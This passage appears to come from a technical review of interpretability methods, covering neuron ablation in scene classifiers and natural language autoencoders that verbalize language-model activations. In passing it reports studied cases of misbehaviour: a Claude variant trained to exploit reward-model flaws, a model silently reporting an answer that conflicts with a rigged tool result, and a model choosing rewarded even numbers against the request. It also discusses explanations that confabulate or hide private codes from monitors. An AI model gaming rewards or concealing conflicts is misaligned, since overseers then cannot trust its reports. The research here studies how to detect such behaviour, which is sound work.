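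The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. In the counting network studied by Huang and Chang, a separate list of activations summarises the whole image. By the middle layers, a linear decoder could read the count from this summary with over 90% accuracy, but copying the summary from another image changed the network's answer only in the final layers. Interventions can also have partial effects. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from one to two but never reached three.

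An intervention on the neurons in S that has no effect is weaker evidence than one with a clear effect, because other parts of the network may compensate and hide the role of those neurons.

### Removing the neurons for a ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on groups of units in a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each a whole channel. To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers compared the areas where it was most active with the objects a separate model had marked in the images.

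They then set units to zero, one at a time, and measured how well the network could still tell a given scene from all the others. They ranked the units by this effect on the training images and tested groups of them on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
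|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of that ability. Averaged across the 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

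A test of S should report results for each class, because a small change in overall accuracy can hide a large drop in one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already proposed scoring a unit by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes in any one class.

Nanda and colleagues found that random parts of a layer can support nearly the full accuracy, but they trained a new classifier on the neurons they kept. Bau and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged, so their results do not contradict that finding. The other 492 units may well carry enough information to recognise a ski resort, and a new classifier might find it, but the existing later layers hardly use it for that purpose. A decoder trained on those units could therefore produce a good picture of a ski resort even though the network can barely recognise one from them.

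The experiment provides strong evidence that the 20 units matter for recognizing ski resorts, but weaker evidence that they matter *because* they detect things like snow, since they may also respond to something else that is common in these photographs. To test the second claim, a researcher would have to change the snow in the photographs and predict the result.

### Editing the picture and mapping it back

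If an explanation identifies a handle, a researcher should be able to use it to predict what happens when the handle is removed. Testing that prediction requires translating an edited picture back into activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) run a similar test on sparse features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They change one feature, convert the result back into activations and add the sparse autoencoder's previously recorded error. They then compare the network's outputs for the original and altered activations. For example, suppressing a feature for sand or grass changed how the model labelled those areas and left the rest of the scene intact.

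The same correction would work for ClaDec. The researcher erases the handle from the reconstruction X̂ to get an edited picture X̂*, runs both pictures through the classifier as far as S, and replaces the original activations with

S(X) + [S(X̂*) − S(X̂)].

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 for the original photograph, 3.5 for the reconstruction and 1.5 for the reconstruction without a handle. Erasing the handle lowered the activation by 2, so the test subtracts 2 from the original 5 and sets the neuron to 3. Setting it to 1.5 instead would lower it by 3.5, and part of that drop would come from the decoder's blur. The explanation passes if the bag score then falls by more than after an edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture. Schneider and Vlachos did not run this test.

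Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes useful controls for such experiments. One passes the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature, which shows the damage from the autoencoder alone. Others suppress a random feature instead of the chosen one, or blur a random part of the image instead of the part where the feature is active.

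Encoding a decoded picture again can also show whether the picture is accurate. Gu and colleagues turned features up or down, decoded the result into a picture, encoded that picture and checked whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in only 64.4% of cases for features of single image patches, where chance would give about half, and in 87.0% for features of the whole image. A picture decoded from an edited feature can therefore look reasonable but fail to show the intended change. The effect on the classifier's decision needs a separate test.

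### A checklist for a decoded subset

Replacing the activations in S needs no decoder, so it makes sense to do this before training one. The rest of the list is ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Replace S with averages or with activations from another image, and do the same with random sets | The network does not use the information in S, or uses it no more than that in other neurons |
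| Keep S and replace the rest of the layer | S contributes to the decision but cannot support it alone |
| Run the reconstruction through the classifier and compare S and the answer with the original's | The picture looks right but does not match the activations |
| Shuffle the activations in S across images before decoding | The decoder's prior supplies the details |
| Train a reference autoencoder with as many code units as S has neurons | The blur comes from the decoder or the short code |
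| Decode the same number of neurons from an untrained copy of the classifier | The detail survives without any learning |
| Decode random sets of the same size | The selection criterion is no better than chance |
| Train an evaluation classifier to predict the network's own answers from the pictures | The pictures omit what distinguishes the network's answers, including its mistakes |
| Cover parts of the input and compare the reconstructions | The picture responds to areas that do not affect the answer |
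| Edit a detail, map it back to S and compare the new answer with the prediction | The detail is visible but does not affect the decision as claimed |
| Ask people to predict the network's answers with and without the explanation | People find the picture clear but draw the wrong conclusion from it |

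## Decoding activations into words

ClaDec's decoders produce images because the classifiers they explain take images as input. A language model takes text, so a decoder for its activations can produce text, usually a short description of what the activations contain. A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to write such descriptions. A sentence is easier to interpret than a blurry image, but its mistakes are harder to notice because a verbalizer writes its guesses as clearly as the rest of the description.

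### One layer and one token

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. Verbalizers usually work on one such list, called an *activation vector*, which has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These numbers come from the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

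Choosing a layer and a token selects the whole activation vector without dividing it into groups, much like choosing one position in a convolutional layer and keeping all its channels. If a description mentions both a rhyme and a rabbit, it doesn't show which of the vector's 3,584 numbers encode the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who developed these verbalizers at Anthropic, acknowledge this limitation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

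Their experiments show that the content of the explanations depends on the layer. They examined a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned these flaws. Explanations from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned the model's individual habits, but not the flaws behind them.

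The explanations also depend on which token is decoded. In another test, a rigged tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the result 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so decoding only the earlier tokens would have missed it.

### Describing part of a vector

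A researcher could describe only a subset S of the vector by replacing the other numbers with their averages and running an existing verbalizer on the result. The input would then be unlike the training data, as in the experiments of Dosovitskiy and Brox. Training a separate verbalizer for each subset would avoid this mismatch.

A decoder can also describe directions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe features that sparse autoencoders had found in Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer model receives a feature's direction in place of the numbers that normally represent a word, and learns to reproduce an existing description of the inputs that activate the feature. For features left out of training, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing ones, compared with 58.5 for copying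 the description of the most similar training feature.

Li and colleagues then applied the explainer to whole activation vectors, for which no reference descriptions exist. Its descriptions predicted where the same direction would be active in other text with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the copying method. In early experiments, the explainers performed poorly on features from outside the residual stream, so they could have difficulty describing a language model's neurons, which sit inside its layers. The descriptions also concern the inputs that activate a direction in general, whereas ClaDec's picture shows what some neurons encode about one input.

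Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention Predictive Concept Decoders, a 2025 method that converts an activation into a small set of learned concepts and answers questions from those concepts alone. This limits what an answer can depend on, but the units are learned concepts rather than neurons a researcher has chosen.

### Verbalizers trained on known answers

LatentQA and *activation oracles* are related approaches that train a language model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about activations. Training requires questions whose answers researchers already know. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives an activation from the conversation and learns to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know the answer because it follows from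 the user's request.

Such data cover only what researchers can find out by other means, so a verbalizer has to generalise to answer questions about anything else. The question can also give away the answer. An activation oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may just guess something plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

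Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report similar problems with invented and vague answers. They add that an oracle may answer correctly by recovering the input text, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the model's processing. Their improved training made the oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

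### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder* needs no known answers. It consists of two language models with the same architecture as the model they explain, whose weights stay frozen. The *activation verbalizer* turns an activation vector h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one where h was recorded, turns z back into a vector ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in four steps:

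1. Record activation vectors while the frozen model reads a large collection of text, and scale each vector to length one.
2. Ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read some of the same text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. Train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This is the *warm start*.
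3. Let the verbalizer write several explanations of each activation, and give each one the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.
4. Meanwhile, train the reconstructor on the new explanations, and repeat.

Step 3 uses *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs receive. Suppose four explanations of the same activation lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. Training makes the first two more likely, because their errors are below the average of 0.25, and the other two less likely. ClaDec can use ordinary derivatives instead because it outputs pixels, which, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

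The reward doesn't require readable text, and in early runs without the warm start, some explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's initial behaviour together prevent this. Because of the warm start, the explanations begin as another model's guesses about what the explained model might be thinking.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*,

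FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Always returning the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

Like ClaDec's reconstruction loss, FVE gives more weight to whatever varies more. In the earlier example, x₁ had variance 9 and x₂ had variance 1. An explanation that conveyed x₁ perfectly and omitted x₂ would have an FVE of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, even if the model's answer depended only on x₂.

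The verbalizer is the encoder of this autoencoder because it produces the intermediate form, and the reconstructor is the decoder. But the verbalizer makes activations readable, as the decoder does in ClaDec.

### The reversed test

ClaDec's loss measures how well the input can be rebuilt from the neurons, whereas a natural language autoencoder's loss measures how well the activations can be rebuilt from the explanation.

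ClaDec and natural language autoencoders penalise different mistakes during training. ClaDec compares the picture people see with the original image, so every wrong pixel increases the loss. A natural language autoencoder compares the original vector with its reconstruction and doesn't check the text people read, so a false sentence increases the loss only if it makes the reconstruction worse.

Suppose an explanation gives x₁ correctly and also states whether x₂ is positive, but is right about x₂ only half the time. The best reconstructor ignores the statement about x₂, so the squared error is 1, the same as without it. The reward therefore provides no incentive to correct or remove the statement about x₂, except that the limited space might hold something more useful.

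Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, so successfully reconstructing the activation from the sentence is not evidence that the description is faithful.

Like ClaDec, the method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the input from an activation. A separate, frozen model then answers questions about the reconstructed text, which readers can inspect and check against the original. Across six kinds of text, the method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative. However, it shows only what an activation preserves of the input, so it may miss a plan for what to write next.

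### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such plan by changing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original). They then replaced the activation at the line break with

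h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. This is called *steering*. Using the difference removes errors that both reconstructions share, as in the test that maps an edited ClaDec picture back to activations.

When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

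The result is good evidence that the reconstructor's vectors affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction might promote the word "mouse" in any context. Another experiment avoids this problem by making an edit that does not mention the desired answer. When asked for an odd number but told that even numbers would earn a reward, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the resulting change in the reconstructor's vector produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

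Both experiments test the reconstructor at least as much as the verbalizer. A person could write a description of the couplet, make the same changes and run both versions through the reconstructor. If that steered the model equally well, successful steering with the verbalizer's description would be weak evidence that it described the activation correctly.

The explanations have also provided useful leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

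### True themes and false details

The explanations often contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation for the couplet that quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations into separate claims and check them against the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics such as names or quotations. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

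They therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true. Looking for recurring claims is similar to counting which details stay the same across several pictures from a generative decoder, and it has the same weakness, since a verbalizer can repeat a guess because it fits the topic.

Removing true claims usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Further training should therefore have reduced false claims, but their share stayed roughly constant in the Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open models, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved.

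Lek and colleagues also tested how useful the explanations were by giving a language model only the explanation and asking it to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, and to pick the true continuation from ten options. The table gives percentages for the autoencoders that Anthropic released, new ones that Lek and colleagues trained in the same way, and their alternative, Flow-NLA.

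| Model and autoencoder | Questions answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7 | 97.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 84.2 | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 60.8 |
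| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 77.5 | 96.0 | 81.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 72.8 |

An explanation can identify the right continuation even when most of its claims are unsupported, probably because the theme is often enough to rule out the other nine. Some unsupported claims may also correctly describe the activation, which can encode an upcoming word, such as "rabbit", that isn't in the source text. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how far to trust statements about the input than statements about upcoming output.

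Flow-NLA addresses a weakness caused by averaging. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the best single guess does not improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative word. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" shows that (1, 0) is the right one of the two. Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims in all three models and was about as useful overall, but most of its claims were still unsupported.

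The warm start also matters. Lek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autoencoders with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but some gave much less plausible explanations than others. Ordinary training also made the claims less plausible there. FVE is therefore a poor way to decide which of two verbalizers is more truthful.

### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

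In the July 2026 preprint *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto used the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to test claims in explanations one at a time. Each test replaced one specific claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. The claim counted as *grounded* if the reconstruction score fell by more than a set threshold. The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, and the original explanations averaged 0.84.

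Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% (about 32 claims) at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10. Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. When the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected that topic only 28% of the time.

The edits have to be precise. One language model that Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The model used for the final figures changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

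Paraphrasing the whole explanation lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, whereas masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstruction therefore depends on the general meaning but hardly on any single detail, partly because the activation seems to lack many of the details. After correction for chance, simple linear probes recovered specific facts from the activation only about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the gist, though a more powerful decoder might recover more.

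The 2% figure means that the reconstruction score provides almost no evidence about whether an individual claim is true. The other 98% of claims may still be true, because a claim can be true without being grounded, for instance if the reconstructor can infer it from the rest of the explanation.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing whole explanations. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the test chose the one closest to the real activation. The activation's own explanation was chosen over explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It was chosen over versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

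The reconstructed vector was typically 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the movement were exactly at right angles, the new error θ would satisfy cos θ = cos 22° · cos 1.6°, which gives about 22.06 degrees. A false detail therefore makes almost no difference to the score.

Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the true one. This probably makes the 60.2% too low, since Lek and colleagues found that most claims from the released autoencoder for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. Many comparisons may have been between two false claims, where even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original.

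### False wording that only one reconstructor can use

Accurate reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. If a verbalizer always writes "market" when a story takes place in a forest, a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to map "market" back to the activation for a forest. The reconstruction is then accurate, but the explanation misleads its readers.

Dingeto looked for such private codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where every fact is known. In one story, Mia carries a compass in the forest, later juggles, and then finds a bead. The table shows what the verbalizer wrote and how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each word.

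| Fact | True word | Word in the explanation | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Final discovery | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The only true word, "Mia", hardly affects the score, while three false words are grounded at a threshold of 0.05. "Paint" is the strangest case because painting appears in the story only after the token whose activation the verbalizer describes. The activation therefore cannot contain it, so the word must give the reconstructor some other information.

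Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. For the facts affected by codes, the share of grounded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words that had been grounded stayed grounded. A similar mismatch appeared in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, where 48% of the verbalizer's words were grounded but only 6% were true.

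The evidence from larger models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. Denamganaï found that paraphrasing the Qwen explanations did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting an explanation of a different activation. These tests would detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one that depends on meaning. For example, the reconstructor might decode both "market" and its paraphrase "bazaar" as a forest. Replacing the reconstructor, as Dingeto did, is a stricter test.

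Dingeto's solution is to train the explained model itself so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6% to about 45%. Because the method changes the model, it cannot explain one whose weights must stay fixed.

### Whether an explanation adds anything to the text

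A true explanation may be of little use if it only repeats the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of their tests of explanation quality. Their explanations sometimes quote the input word for word but are too short to reproduce all of it.

Tests that look for hidden information are more informative. In one, an automated investigator had to discover why a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely, without access to the data that had caused the behaviour. According to Anthropic, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

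But the verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the strange model, so its weights already contained information about the reward model's flaws. It could have mentioned the flaws because the activation encoded them or because it tended to write about them anyway, much as an image decoder adds buckles to handbags because they are common. Giving the verbalizer activations from unrelated prompts would help separate these two causes. If it mentioned the flaws just as often, the explanations would reveal information stored in the model's weights, but not what the model was processing at that token.

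Another approach tests whether explanations help predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model reads a transcript and estimates how changing the input would change the explained model's behaviour. It can make up to five requests to a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. Comparing its predictions with those of a model that sees only the transcript shows what the tools add. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding that, for such predictions, tools of this kind added nothing beyond the explained model's written reasoning. In its own experiments, reconstructing activations more accurately did not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.
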